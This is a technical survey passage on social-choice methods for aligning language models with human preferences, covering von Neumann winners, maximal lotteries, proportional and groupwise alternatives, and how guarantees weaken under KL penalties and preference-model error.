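Liu and colleagues show that Condorcet winners become rare as the number of answers grows, but this doesn't help minority groups much, because the result applies to small panels and not to the whole population. Suppose answers A, B and C have Luce weights of 2, 1 and 1. Half of the population then ranks A first, a quarter ranks B first, and a quarter ranks C first. A beats each of the others by two to one, so the von Neumann winner for the whole population always answers A, and the half that prefers B or C never gets its favorite.

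Even a policy that does mix can leave out a large group's favorite. In the four-answer example described earlier, the winner gives A, B and C a third each and never gives D. Three equal groups with the following rankings produce exactly those majorities:

- D, A, B, C
- B, C, D, A
- C, A, B, D

The policy never chooses D, which a third of the people rank first, but chooses A a third of the time even though nobody ranks it first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the equilibrium can leave out some preferences in this example, and they call for refined methods.

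### How a cycle divides the probability

When three groups form a cycle and each group's favorite does get some probability, the weights still don't follow the groups' sizes. Let a be the share of raters who rank A, B, C, let b be the share who rank B, C, A, and let c be the share who rank C, A, B. Each share is below one half, and they add up to 1. The winner's weight on A is proportional to the margin between the other two answers, B and C. The first two groups prefer B to C and the third prefers C to B, so this margin is a + b − c, which equals 1 − 2c. The same steps for the other answers give

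p(A) = 1 − 2c, p(B) = 1 − 2a, p(C) = 1 − 2b.

These add up to 1, so they need no rescaling. The group with share c ranks A second, and the pattern is the same for B and C. An answer's weight is therefore 1 minus twice the share of the group that ranks it second, and the size of the group that ranks it first doesn't appear in the formula.

In the 40/35/25 population, the policy chooses the three groups' favorites 50%, 20% and 30% of the time, respectively. The table shows how often each group gets its first, second and last choice.

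| Group | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% who rank A, B, C | 50% | 20% | 30% |
| 35% who rank B, C, A | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| 25% who rank C, A, B | 30% | 50% | 20% |

The 25% group gets its first choice more often than the 35% group does, and its last choice much less often.

Gaining supporters doesn't necessarily help an answer either. Suppose 5% of the population moves from the C group to the B group, making the shares 40% for A, 40% for B and 20% for C. The policy still gives answer B 20% of the time, because the group that ranks B second hasn't changed in size. C's probability falls to 20%, and A's rises to 60% although A gained no supporters.

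An answer can even lose probability because people rank it higher. Suppose 35% rank A, B, C, 5% rank A, C, B, 35% rank B, C, A and 25% rank C, A, B. The von Neumann winner gives C a third of the time. If the 5% now move C from second place to first, C's weight drops to 30%. The move increases C's margin over A, but in a cycle that margin determines the weight on B, not C. Kim and colleagues list this failure of monotonicity among the weaknesses of maximal lotteries. The Borda rule doesn't have this weakness.

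The weights also jump when the cycle ends. With groups of 49.9%, 25.05% and 25.05%, the von Neumann winner chooses A 49.9% of the time, B 0.2% and C 49.9%. The second and third groups are the same size, but C, the favorite of one, gets about 250 times the probability of B, the favorite of the other. If a few people per thousand then change their minds and push the first group past one half, A becomes the Condorcet winner and C drops from 49.9% to zero, so the quarter of the population that favors C loses everything it gained from mixing.

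### An example offered as alignment with diversity

Munos and colleagues argue that the game's solution can reflect the diversity of human preferences better than a reward does, using the three-type population mentioned earlier. Each type cares about only one pair of answers:

| Type | Share of people | Only definite preference | Share at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 − ε | y2 over y1 | 23.3% |
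| 2 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y1 over y3 | 38.3% |
| 3 | 1/3 + ε/2 | y3 over y2 | 38.3% |

At ε = 0, the winner gives each answer a third of the time, which matches the share of people who favor it. Munos and colleagues accurately describe the mixture near this point as close to uniform. But the match with the shares depends on the symmetry at ε = 0. In general, the winner gives y1 and y2 with probability 1/3 + ε/2 each and y3 with probability 1/3 − ε. At ε = 0.1, the type that favors y3 makes up 38.3% of people, but the winner gives y3 only 23.3% of the time. The type that favors y2 makes up 23.3% of people, and the winner gives y2 38.3% of the time.

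The three probabilities equal the shares of the three types, but each type's share goes to the answer it has no opinion about, not the one it favors. This is because an answer's probability depends on the margin between the other two, which here is the share of people who care only about those two. Types 2 and 3 are equally large, but type 2 gets the answer it likes 38.3% of the time and the one it dislikes 23.3%, while type 3 gets the reverse.

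The argument about smoothness, described earlier, is better. Near ε = 0, a small error in measuring this population barely changes the von Neumann winner, but it can reverse a reward-maximizing policy's choice. This advantage lasts only while the preference cycle does. Near ε = 1/3, type 1 has almost disappeared, and the winner gives y1 and y2 about half the time each. If even a few people who prefer y1 to y2 replace the last of type 1, y1 beats both other answers and its probability jumps from one half to 1.

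### Giving each view its share

Random dictatorship draws one rater at random and gives that rater's favorite answer, so each answer's probability equals the share of people who rank it first. Kim and colleagues use this as their ideal and measure how close a policy comes to it by α, the smallest ratio of an answer's probability to that share. Random dictatorship has α = 1. The von Neumann winner can't guarantee any positive α, because in the two-answer example B has supporters but zero probability, which makes α = 0.

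Pairwise comparisons don't show which options people rank first. *Provable Multi-Party Reinforcement Learning with Diverse Human Feedback* (Zhong, Deng and colleagues, 2024) describes a population in which half rank A, C, B and half rank B, C, A, so every pair ties. Every pair would also tie if half ranked A, B, C and half ranked C, B, A, but then half would rank C first and nobody would rank B first.

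This ambiguity limits every method that uses only pairwise data. When all pairs tie among M answers, any of them might be the favorite of half the population. Some answer must get a probability of at most 1/M, and if half the population favors that one, α is at most (1/M)/(1/2), or 2/M. Kim and colleagues prove that no such method can guarantee a higher α. With a thousand possible answers, the limit is 0.002.

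Their own method works well when few answers are serious contenders. It finds each answer's win rate in its worst matchup, u. Anyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to every rival, so the answer's share of first choices can't exceed u. The policy then gives each answer a probability proportional to its u. In the 40/35/25 population, the values of u are exactly 40%, 35% and 25%, so the policy matches the sizes of all three groups. In the 50/5/45 population, it gives A 52%, B 43% and C 5%. Nobody ranks C first, so its share is slightly too high, but B's share is close to the 45% of people who rank it first.

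The method gives up the even-chance guarantee. In the 40/35/25 population, the proportional policy wins 47.25% of comparisons against a rival that always answers A. With two answers, it wins m/2 + (1 − m)² against a rival that always gives the majority's answer, where m is the majority's share. Its win rate is 49.5% for a 51% majority and reaches its minimum of 43.75% at m = 75%, so the worst loss is modest in this simple case.

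It can be larger elsewhere. Kim and colleagues tested their method on rankings of 20 movies by 1,297 people. They then used it to fine-tune a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and compared the results with those of direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. The win rates below are against a random choice of movie in the movie test and against the starting model in the language model tests.

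| Test | Proportional method: win rate | α | Comparison method: win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movies | 59.9% | 0.49 | 77.1% (NLHF) | 0 |
| Favorite colors | 61.6% | 0.09 | 85.7% (DPO) | 0.00 |
| Answers by level of expertise | 76.1% | 0.14 | 77.0% (DPO) | 0.13 |
| Answers by style | 84.0% | 0.50 | 84.8% (DPO) | 0.38 |

Proportionality lowers performance sharply in the first two tests. In the last two, which use real prompts, the drop is under one percentage point, but the gain in α is also small for expertise. Kim and colleagues attribute the small effect there to noise from the language model that sorted answers into groups. They didn't train a language model with NLHF, so these results don't show how far a trained von Neumann winner would fall short on the same prompts.

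Proportionality made the movie system harder to manipulate. When one group misreported its rankings, the probability of its favorite rose by an average of 0.061 under RLHF, 0.012 under NLHF, and less than 0.001 under a version of the proportional method that leaned slightly toward answers with a higher u.

*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) preserves disagreement differently, by fitting a small collection of reward functions whose rankings differ about as often as people's do. If 40% of annotators prefer one answer to another, 40% of the reward functions should score it higher. Each function has its own policy, so each policy expresses a coherent viewpoint. For the 40/35/25 population, twenty functions suffice, with eight using the first group's ranking, seven the second's and five the third's. A system that draws one of the twenty policies at random for each user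 gives A, B and C in those proportions.

The collection needs no group labels, and a number of functions proportional to 1/ε is enough for an average error of ε. But the average error can be low even when the collection omits a small group's preferences, and the paper proves that leaving out extreme outliers barely harms the calibration. This is useful if the outliers are careless raters, but it can also exclude a small minority with unusual needs. The collection also can't determine which viewpoints people hold in Zhong and colleagues' example, where two quite different pairs of viewpoints match the same tied comparisons.

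### Treating groups separately

If a system can tell which groups a user belongs to, it can use different answer probabilities for different groups instead of one set for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* proposes GLHF, which trains a single policy whose probabilities depend on the user's groups. It guarantees the von Neumann condition for every listed group at once, meaning that within each group, no fixed distribution over answers beats the policy by more than a small error.

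If groups didn't overlap, one could compute a separate von Neumann winner for each. But real users belong to several groups and still receive one answer. K groups can produce up to 2^K combinations of memberships, too many to train a separate policy for each. GLHF keeps a distribution for each group, combines the ones that apply to the current user, and updates them after that user's single comparison. The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it is inversely proportional to the size of the smallest group. If that group were half as large, the same precision would require about twice as many raters in total.

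In the two-answer example, a policy with access to each user's preference gives everyone their favorite answer. Against a rival that always answers A, it ties among the 51% who prefer A and wins among the other 49%, so its overall win rate is 74.5%. This exceeds the usual ceiling of one half because the rival doesn't have access to users' preferences. In the coffee-rating test, GLHF reduced the average distortion for the worst-served group to 1.08, well below NLHF's figure.

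The protection covers only groups that the designer lists in advance and that the system can recognize both in training and in use. Majority rule still applies within each group, so if the members of a listed group split 51% to 49% and nothing else distinguishes them, the policy can ignore the 49%. The method works best when almost everyone in a group shares a favorite, and the group's distortion then approaches 1.

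Zhong and colleagues keep a single policy but give every party an equal vote, whatever its size. Their multi-party von Neumann winner averages the parties' tables of margins and then solves the game defined by that average. If the three groups in the 40/35/25 population are the parties, each group's favorite gets one third of the probability. The result depends on who counts as a party, since a group that splits into two parties gets two votes.

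Equal votes still don't guarantee anything to each party. If two of three parties prefer A to B, the third gets nothing. If the 51% and the 49% are two parties, A and B tie, and always answering A remains a valid winner. For parties with transitive preferences, Zhong and colleagues do prove that the policy rarely gives an answer when every party likes some other answer at least as much. They calculate the winner from cautious estimates of the margins, and how cautious these must be depends on the party with the fewest comparisons for each pair.

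The same paper describes stronger protection for parties whose preferences follow rewards. One version maximizes the product of the parties' gains over their worst answers. The product is zero if any party gains nothing, so the method gives every party some gain when it can. In the two-answer example, a policy that may randomize would give A half the time and B half the time. The method needs more data because the comparisons have to cover each party's worst answers as well as the good ones, and the error bound grows with the number of parties.

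### Changing only what everyone accepts

*Stochastically Dominant Preference Optimization* (Farajzadeh, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) starts from an existing policy and requires that nobody end up worse off. Its method, SDPO, moves probability from one output to another only if every ranker likes the second at least as much. Each ranker's expected reward then stays the same or rises under any reward function that fits their ranking, so the method doesn't require measuring how strongly anyone feels.

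They tested it on a simulated robot that moves from a starting point to a goal. Two rankers preferred short routes, but only one of them also wanted to avoid certain gray areas. The table compares the reward gains of SDPO and Swamy and colleagues' Self-Play Preference Optimization, in standard deviations of the starting policy's reward.

| Method | Gain for ranker 1 | Gain for ranker 2 | Average gain | Win rate over the starting policy, rankers 1 and 2 |
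|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | +1.800 | −0.223 | +1.772 | 96.6% and 40.8% |
| SDPO | +0.620 | +0.438 | +1.090 | 69.2% and 72.1% |

Self-play made the second ranker worse off than before training. SDPO helped both rankers, but its average gain was more than a third smaller than self-play's. Its win rate over the starting policy was higher, averaging 70.7% across the two rankers, compared with 68.7% for self-play.

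With only two rankers, who agreed that shorter was better, there was plenty of room for improvements both would accept, but a larger population leaves less. In the 40/35/25 population, no pair of answers has unanimous support in either direction, so SDPO can't move any probability. The same is true of the two-answer example. If the starting model answers A 95% of the time, it will continue to do so, and the 49% are protected only from getting their preferred answer even less often.

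### The majoritarian's reply

A defender of the von Neumann winner can answer that this is what majority rule means. In the two-answer example, moving any probability from A to B displeases 51% of people to please 49%. Kim and colleagues prove that no rule can both guarantee a positive α and always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one. In that case, the only von Neumann winner is the policy that always gives the Condorcet winner, so a rule that guarantees proportional protection must sometimes give up the even-chance guarantee and choose a policy that loses to some rival.

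The majority may also consist of different people on each question. Suppose 70% agree on every question, but who is in the 70% varies at random. Each person then gets their preferred answer 70% of the time under majority rule and 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²) under proportional randomization, so everyone does better under majority rule in the long run. But if the same 30% are outvoted on every question, majority rule never gives them what they want, while the proportional policy does so 30% of the time. The reply is therefore much weaker for lasting differences of language, religion or disability than for scattered differences of taste.

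The case against a proportional policy is strongest on questions of fact. If 10% of raters prefer a false answer about a drug dose, a proportional policy gives that answer to 10% of all users, most of whom would have preferred the true one. Liu and colleagues themselves worry about suppressed minorities mainly when a prompt asks for an opinion.

The weights inside a cycle are harder for a majoritarian to defend. Every answer in the cycle loses to another, so no majority supports giving the 35% group's favorite less weight than the 25% group's. The best defense is that these are the only weights no rival can beat. That may matter to a company comparing its model with a competitor's, but it gives the 35% group no reason to accept them.

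The reply also assumes that everybody has to get the same policy. When a system can recognize what different users want, the majority loses nothing if the minority gets its own answer, so being outnumbered is no reason to deny the minority one. There are still reasons to limit this tailoring. Halpern and colleagues caution that it can narrow what people read and reinforce the views they already hold.

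## How the guarantee depends on prompts, raters, rivals and sampled pairs

A von Neumann winner is defined relative to particular prompts, raters and rivals, and it can stop being a winner when any of these changes. The phrase "comparison distribution" can refer to any of the three, or to the pairs of answers that engineers showed to raters while collecting data. These sampled pairs play no part in the definition of the winner. To set estimation error aside, suppose that engineers have unlimited data and compute the winner exactly.

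### Prompts: one average or many guarantees

Dudík and colleagues use a policy-by-policy table in which each entry M(π,ρ) is the expected margin of policy π over policy ρ on a randomly drawn prompt. The winner's even chance against every policy on the list is therefore also an average over prompts.

That average can hide a serious weakness. Suppose a company must choose between two models, and 70% of its traffic is everyday prompts and 30% is medical prompts. Raters prefer the first model's answer on 70% of everyday prompts but only 10% of medical prompts. Its overall win rate is 0.7 × 70% + 0.3 × 10% = 52%, so the von Neumann winner always uses the first model, even though it loses nine out of ten medical comparisons. If everyday prompts fell below two thirds of the traffic, the von Neumann winner would always use the second model instead, even if the models and the raters' preferences stayed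 the same.

Now suppose the company can send everyday prompts to the first model and medical prompts to the second. The combined policy beats the first model 62% of the time and the second 64% of the time. It is the new winner, and it has at least an even chance against either model on each kind of prompt.

If every policy is allowed, the guarantee holds for each prompt separately. If some answer b beat the winner on one prompt, a rival policy could give b on that prompt and copy the winner's probabilities on every other prompt. The rival would tie with the winner on average on the copied prompts and win on the remaining one. It would then beat the winner overall, which contradicts the guarantee.

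The argument needs the prompt to have a positive probability, which Munos and colleagues assume for all prompts. Beyond that, how often each prompt occurs doesn't matter, because each prompt has its own game and its own solution. But if a kind of prompt never occurs in the distribution that defines the winner, the policy can answer it badly without violating any guarantee.

Between these extremes, the guarantee holds for any group of prompts on which policies can change their answers without changing their answers to other prompts. Dudík and colleagues mention decision trees as a possible set of policies. A small tree might separate medical prompts from everyday ones without distinguishing one medical prompt from another, so its guarantee would cover medical prompts as a group but not each of them. A language model uses the same parameters for all prompts, so changing its answers to one kind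 of prompt can change its answers to others. Its guarantee probably also lies between the two extremes.

Restricting the policies can create a cycle that no individual prompt has. Suppose a company has three models, X, Y and Z, and law, medicine and cooking each make up a third of the prompts. All raters rank the models X > Y > Z on law, Y > Z > X on medicine, and Z > X > Y on cooking. Each subject has a clear best model, but overall X beats Y, Y beats Z and Z beats X, each on two thirds of prompts. If the company has to pick a model before it sees the prompt, the von Neumann winner picks each one a third of the time. Against a rival that always uses X, this mixture wins 17% of the time on law, 83% on medicine and 50% on cooking. If the company can pick after reading the prompt, it uses the best model for each subject and has no reason to randomize.

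### Raters: a different population can have a different winner

Even a guarantee for each prompt averages over the people who judge the answers. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (Khalaf, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the winner can depend on who those people are. In its example, English speakers and Spanish speakers compare three models, and every majority within a group is 80% to 20%. English speakers prefer model 1 to both others and model 2 to model 3. Spanish speakers agree except that they prefer model 3 to model 1, which completes a cycle. The rule for three-answer cycles gives the winner for any mix of the two groups.

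| Share of English speakers | Model 1 | Model 2 | Model 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |
| 40% | 45.5% | 9.1% | 45.5% |
| 49% | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% |
| 51% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Between 49% and 51%, model 3's probability drops from nearly half to zero. The smoothness that Munos and colleagues point to holds only while the cycle exists. Khalaf and colleagues call the solution highly sensitive to differences between raters.

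Win rates are much more stable than the weights, as in the earlier case of a cycle giving way to a Condorcet winner. Replacing 1% of the raters changes any win rate by at most one percentage point, so the old winner still wins at least 49% of the time against every rival. In the example, a company that expects 51% of raters to speak English always uses model 1. If only 49% do, model 1 still wins 49.4% of comparisons against model 3. A large error about the population lowers the win rate more, since model 1 wins only 20% of the time against model 3 if all the raters speak Spanish.

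A policy keeps its guarantee under every mix of the two groups exactly when it is a winner in each group, because its margin in a mixed population is an average of its margins in the groups. No policy meets this condition here, since the only winner for English speakers is model 1 and the only winner for Spanish speakers is the even draw.

Khalaf and colleagues propose robust lotteries for such cases. A robust lottery has the best possible worst-case result across all rivals and a range of populations. The designer sets that range by deciding how much of the weight on the groups could shift from one group to another. If none can, the robust lottery is an ordinary von Neumann winner. If all of it can, the range includes populations in which every rater comes from a single group. In the example, the robust lottery for that range picks model 1 two thirds of the time and model 2 one third.

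| Policy | Worst win rate with English speakers | Worst win rate with Spanish speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Always model 1 | 50% | 20% |
| Even draw | 30% | 50% |
| Robust lottery | 40% | 40% |

The robust lottery raises the worst result from 20% or 30% to 40%, but it loses to model 1, 40% to 60%, in both groups and therefore in every mix of them. It includes model 2, which both groups consider worse than model 1, only because model 2 beats model 3. A company whose main competitor uses model 1 would do better to use model 1 as well.

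Khalaf and colleagues also tested robust lotteries on votes from LMArena, formerly called Chatbot Arena, grouping the votes by the language of the prompt. The ordinary winner put all its weight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The lottery that allowed for any mix of languages spread its weight over four models: Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek R1, Llama 4 Maverick and Opus 4. On votes not used to compute the lotteries, allowing for larger shifts in the mix of languages raised the win rate in the worst-off group and slightly lowered it in the best-off groups. The results were similar on HUMAINE, a dataset that records the raters' ethnic groups.

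The language result partly reflects differences between prompts, because a model may lose among Polish speakers by writing poor Polish. A policy can detect the language of a prompt, so it could use a different lottery for each language and keep the full guarantee in each. Robust lotteries are more useful for differences between raters that the policy can't detect.

Ahmed, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Nash Alignment under Preference Uncertainty*, don't need to identify groups. They look for the policy with the best worst-case win rate against any rival, under any table of preference probabilities within a certain KL divergence of the measured table. The limit applies to the total divergence over all pairs, so a large change in one pair leaves less room for changes in others.

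In the two-answer population with a 51% majority for A, the limit might allow A's true support to be anywhere from 47% to 55%. Without the KL penalty on the policy, always answering A could then win as little as 47% of the time, and always answering B as little as 45%. Answering A 62.5% of the time and B 37.5% wins at least 48.1% of the time. This improves the guarantee only slightly, but supporters of B now get their answer more than a third of the time instead of never. If the whole range were above 50%, the robust policy would always answer A.

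The guaranteed win rate can't exceed one half, because a rival can still copy the policy, and it is generally lower. It is also hard to compute, so Ahmed and colleagues solve an easier substitute game whose value doesn't overstate the worst case it approximates. In small test games, their policy had a better worst case than an NLHF baseline on every prompt when the test used the same limit as the training. In a summarization task, outside AI judges preferred the policy's answers to the baseline's in five of six configurations. Ahmed and colleagues present these experiments as illustrations, not as a check of the guarantee.

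### Rivals: duplicates, removals and new answers

The guarantee applies to every rival on the list, so it depends on which rivals are listed, not on how often each one turns up. A list of every text up to a maximum length leaves out only longer answers. But a leaderboard covers only the models its operators have entered, and a method such as Best-of-Nash covers only the batch of answers it has drawn.

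An exact duplicate, like the reworded answer A′ described earlier, only splits the original's probability with it. Khalaf and colleagues extend this result to inferior versions, such as older checkpoints of a model. If a new version does no better than the original against any opponent, a policy that doesn't lose to the original can't lose to the new version either, so the old winner remains a winner.

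The winner also remains a winner if an answer it never gives is removed. It has to satisfy one inequality for each rival, and removing a rival only deletes that rival's inequality. In the four-answer example where A, B and C form a cycle and D gets no weight, the even draw over A, B and C is still the winner after D is removed.

*Deviation Ratings* (2025) credits maximal lotteries with two properties that no single method had previously been shown to combine: independence of clones and independence of irrelevant alternatives. The second property means that the winner for a set of answers depends only on comparisons within that set. Removing an answer that the winner gives can still change the ratio in which it gives the others. In the 40/35/25 population, the winner gives A and B in a ratio of 5 to 2. Without C, it always gives A, even though nobody has changed their mind about A and B.

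A new answer can overturn the winner without beating every existing answer. Suppose the 40/35/25 population is offered a new answer D, which 60% of raters prefer to A, 45% prefer to B, and 50% prefer to C. Against the old winner, D wins 0.5 × 60% + 0.2 × 45% + 0.3 × 50% = 54% of the time, so the old guarantee fails and the weights change.

| Answer | Weight before D | Weight after D |
|---|---|---|
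| A | 50% | 16.7% |
| B | 20% | 33.3% |
| C | 30% | 0% |
| D | – | 50% |

C drops out, although it ties the newcomer, and B gains. No one could have predicted this from the original table of preferences. A company can quickly check whether its policy's guarantee holds against a new competitor by computing a single average win rate, but if the policy fails, the company has to solve the game again.

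Near-duplicates are harder to deal with than exact ones. Halpern and colleagues note that they can affect a maximal lottery however closely they resemble the original. Suppose 50.1% of raters prefer A to B, so the winner always answers A. Someone then adds A*, a light rewording of A, and raters prefer A* to A and B to A*, each by 50.1% to 49.9%. Only two raters in a thousand need to rank B between the two versions for this to happen. The three answers now form a cycle with equal margins, so the winner gives each a third of the time, including B, which it never gave before.

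Like a small change in the raters, adding the near-duplicate A* barely changes how well the old policy does. Always answering A now loses to A*, but 49.9% of raters still prefer A. If the original and the near-duplicate have almost the same win rate against every answer, the old winner still has an almost even chance or better against any answer. Near-duplicates therefore matter little to an engineer who cares only about win rates, but they do matter to one who needs the same question to get the same answer next month.

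*Independence of Approximate Clones* (Delemazure, 2026) shows a similar weakness in voting rules that don't use lotteries. Two candidates are perfect clones if every voter ranks them next to each other, and one measure of how far they fall short is the share of voters who don't. Instant Runoff Voting, Ranked Pairs and Schulze's rule are unaffected by perfect clones, but with four or more candidates, all three can be affected when even a tiny share of voters separates the clones. In data from Scottish local elections, mini-jury deliberations and figure skating competitions, the closer two candidates were to being perfect clones, the less often removing one of them changed the result. This suggests that the worst cases are uncommon in practice, but these contests had far fewer options than a language model has.

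### Sampled pairs: why a preference model can ignore them

Before anyone can compute a winner, engineers have to estimate the preference probabilities, and they choose which pairs of answers raters see. Munos and colleagues argue that this choice affects a fitted reward but not an ideal preference model, which takes two answers as input and predicts which one a rater will prefer. Suppose raters see a pair (a, b) with frequency w, and the model assigns probability q to a rater preferring a. The pair contributes

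w · [P(a over b)·log q + P(b over a)·log(1 − q)]

to the quantity that training maximizes. The best value of q is P(a over b), whatever w is, as long as w is positive. A pair that raters see a thousand times as often as another therefore gets the same prediction that it would have had otherwise. The margins stay the same, and so does the von Neumann winner.

A reward model gives each answer a single score and uses it in every comparison. When no set of scores fits all the comparisons, frequent pairs affect the fitted scores more. Munos and colleagues prove that whenever a Bradley–Terry reward mispredicts some pair, some other way of sampling the same answers would produce different rewards. The proof uses the fact that fitting makes each answer's predicted average win rate against the sampled answers equal its observed rate. If the reward mispredicts how often a beats b, then sampling b more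 often breaks that equality for a, and the reward has to change to restore it.

The 50/5/45 population shows how this can change the chosen answer. Let c be the share of C among the sampled answers, and suppose engineers draw the two answers in each pair independently. A fitted reward ranks answers by their Borda scores, which here are their average win rates against a sampled answer. A and B differ as follows:

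- Against A, B does 5 points worse than A does (45% instead of 50%).
- Against B, B does 5 points worse than A does (50% instead of 55%).
- Against C, B does 40 points better than A does (95% instead of 55%).

B's lead over A is therefore 0.40·c − 0.05·(1 − c) = 0.45·c − 0.05. It is positive only if c is more than one ninth, regardless of how the remaining samples divide between A and B. The table assumes they divide equally.

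| Share of C among sampled answers | Borda score of A | Borda score of B | Fitted reward prefers | Von Neumann winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 52.6% | 49.9% | A | A |
| 11.1% (one ninth) | 52.8% | 52.8% | Neither | A |
| 20% | 53% | 57% | B | A |
| 33.3% | 53.3% | 63.3% | B | A |

C loses to both other answers, and neither method would ever choose it, but how often it appears in the data decides which of the other two gets the higher reward. Several rewordings of C would have the same effect, which is one reason Halpern and colleagues worry about clones in reward learning. They point out that the number of variants of an answer often reflects how engineers sampled and filtered the text.

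The dependence matters more when training has several rounds. Suppose the starting model gives C 20% of the time. The first reward is highest for B, so training moves the model toward B and makes C rare. A reward fitted to samples from the new model is then highest for A, so the second round undoes the first. In the 40/35/25 population, the rounds might never settle, because the reward is highest for C when the samples are mostly A, for B when they are mostly C, and for A when they are mostly B. Munos and colleagues conclude that engineers have to relearn a reward model in each round but can keep a preference model and add new data to it.

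Replacing the reward with preference probabilities does not by itself remove this dependence. Identity preference optimization (IPO), which Azar and colleagues introduced, maximizes the chance of beating a fixed policy, subject to a KL penalty. *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation* (Calandriello, Guo and colleagues, 2024) explains that in the usual offline version, this fixed policy is the one that generated the data. With a very weak penalty, offline IPO therefore picks the answer with the highest Borda score among the sampled answers, and in the 50/5/45 population it switches from A to B at the same one-ninth threshold. The paper also proves that if the samples come from the current policy instead, the solution is the equilibrium of the penalized preference game. The von Neumann winner does not depend on the sampled pairs because its opponent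 can be any rival, not just a typical one from the dataset.

Even with unlimited data, the guarantee requires raters to compare every relevant pair at least some of the time. Khalaf and colleagues enter a margin of zero when nobody has compared two models. If nobody had compared A with B in the 50/5/45 population, this convention would make them look tied, and always answering B would count as a winner even though 55% of raters prefer A. The guarantee also requires that the raters for every pair come from the same population. If English speakers judged some pairs and Spanish speakers judged others, the resulting table would not represent either group or any mix of the two, and changing which pairs each group judged could change the winner.

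Munos and colleagues acknowledge that their argument assumes a preference model that can represent every probability exactly and has unlimited data. A real model is more accurate where it has seen more comparisons, so its errors, and the policy computed from it, can still depend on which pairs were sampled. They therefore say only that they expect a preference model to depend on the sampling much less than a reward model does.

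## How much of the guarantee a trained policy keeps

The even-chance guarantee holds for an exact winner of a game with exact preference probabilities. Language-model training usually adds a KL penalty to that game, stops before reaching the equilibrium, and takes its preference probabilities from a model instead of from raters. Each of these changes lowers the win rate that the theory guarantees against a given rival. Simple formulas give the size of each loss, but the loss from the preference model depends on a number that is very hard to measure.

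### The floor under a KL penalty

Let D(π) be the KL divergence of a policy π from the reference policy, which is the average of log(π(a)/π_ref(a)) over the answers a that π gives. With natural logarithms, its unit is the nat. Munos and colleagues define the payoff of π against a rival ρ in the penalized game as

P(π over ρ) − τ·D(π) + τ·D(ρ)

Each side pays for its own divergence. A policy that meets an identical policy still gets exactly 1/2, so the game remains symmetric. It has exactly one equilibrium policy, π*. No rival can push the payoff of π* below 1/2, and rearranging that inequality gives the floor:

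P(π* over ρ) ≥ 1/2 + τ·D(π*) − τ·D(ρ)

A rival that is no further from the reference than π* is therefore beats π* with probability at most 1/2. The reference policy has zero divergence, so π* beats it with probability at least 1/2 + τ·D(π*). Since a probability can't exceed 1, D(π*) is at most 1/(2τ), which is 50 nats when τ = 0.01.

Rivals further from the reference than π* may beat it more than half the time. At τ = 0.01, the floor on π*'s win rate is 0.2 against a rival 30 nats further away, and zero at 50 nats. A text policy can easily be that far away. If the reference policy gives each token of a 200-token answer a probability of one half, a rival that always gives this answer has a divergence of 139 nats. The floor against this rival is below zero, so π* has no guarantee against it.

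This weakness is in the policy itself, not just in a loose proof. As explained earlier, π* multiplies each answer's reference probability by a factor that depends on exp(P(a over π*)/τ). At τ = 0.01, that factor can't exceed e¹⁰⁰. The 200-token answer has a reference probability of e⁻¹³⁹, so π* gives it with probability below 10⁻¹⁶ even if every rater prefers it to everything else.

The floor is much more useful against rivals that change what an answer says but keep the reference policy's variety of wording. Suppose the reference policy reaches the correct diagnosis in one answer in 1,000. A rival that always gives this diagnosis, worded as the reference policy would word it, diverges from the reference policy by log 1,000, or 6.9 nats, so the floor against it is at least 0.43.

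Divergence is also an average over prompts. A rival could copy π* on 99% of prompts and have 100 nats more divergence than π* on the remaining 1%. Its average divergence would be 1 nat greater, so the overall floor would be 0.49, but the rival may win every comparison on that 1%.

With few answers and a weak penalty, the trained policy loses very little of the guarantee. In the earlier example with two equally likely answers, one of which 90% of raters prefer, π* gives the better answer 98% of the time when τ = 0.1. Against a rival that always gives the better answer, its guaranteed minimum win rate is 49.1% and its actual win rate is 49.3%.

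### A hard limit instead of a penalty

Engineers can instead drop the penalty and forbid any policy whose KL divergence exceeds a fixed limit. The survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (Cai, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) states that when both players choose from the same class of policies, the winner has at least an even chance against every policy in that class. The policies within a KL limit form a suitable class because any mixture of two of them is also within the limit. The winner therefore has at least an even chance against every policy within the limit, but this argument does not cover policies beyond it.

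The penalized winner is also a winner under a hard limit equal to its own distance from the reference policy. If that distance is 12 nats, for example, it has at least an even chance against every rival within 12 nats. The practical difference is that engineers choose a hard limit directly, while the distance under a penalty depends on τ and the raters' preferences.

### Unfinished training and a wrong preference model

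Training stops at some policy π that only approximates the equilibrium. Cai and colleagues measure the shortfall by the duality gap, which is the best payoff any rival can get against π minus w, the worst payoff π can get against any rival. In a symmetric game, the rival's best payoff is 1 − w, so the gap is 1 − 2w. If the gap is at most ε, w is at least 1/2 − ε/2. Some papers instead define ε as 1/2 − w, in which case the same ε lets w fall twice as far below 1/2.

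Errors in the preference model have an equally simple effect. If the model's probability for every pair of answers is within δ of the raters' true probability, any average of those probabilities is also within δ, so the floor falls by at most δ. Together, the three losses give

P(π over ρ) ≥ 1/2 − ε/2 − δ + τ·D(π) − τ·D(ρ)

| Source of loss | Example | Reduction in the floor |
|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | τ = 0.01, rival 5 nats further away | 5 points |
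| Unfinished training | ε = 0.04 | 2 points |
| Preference-model error | δ = 0.05 | 5 points |
| All three | | 12 points, leaving 38% |

Engineers know τ, can estimate the divergences, and can compute ε in a small game. δ is harder to determine because it has to cover every pair that a rival might create, including answers unlike any in the training data. Formenti and colleagues point out that comparisons don't directly constrain the model on such answers. Training makes this worse because it moves the policy toward answers that the model overrates, so the errors don't average out.

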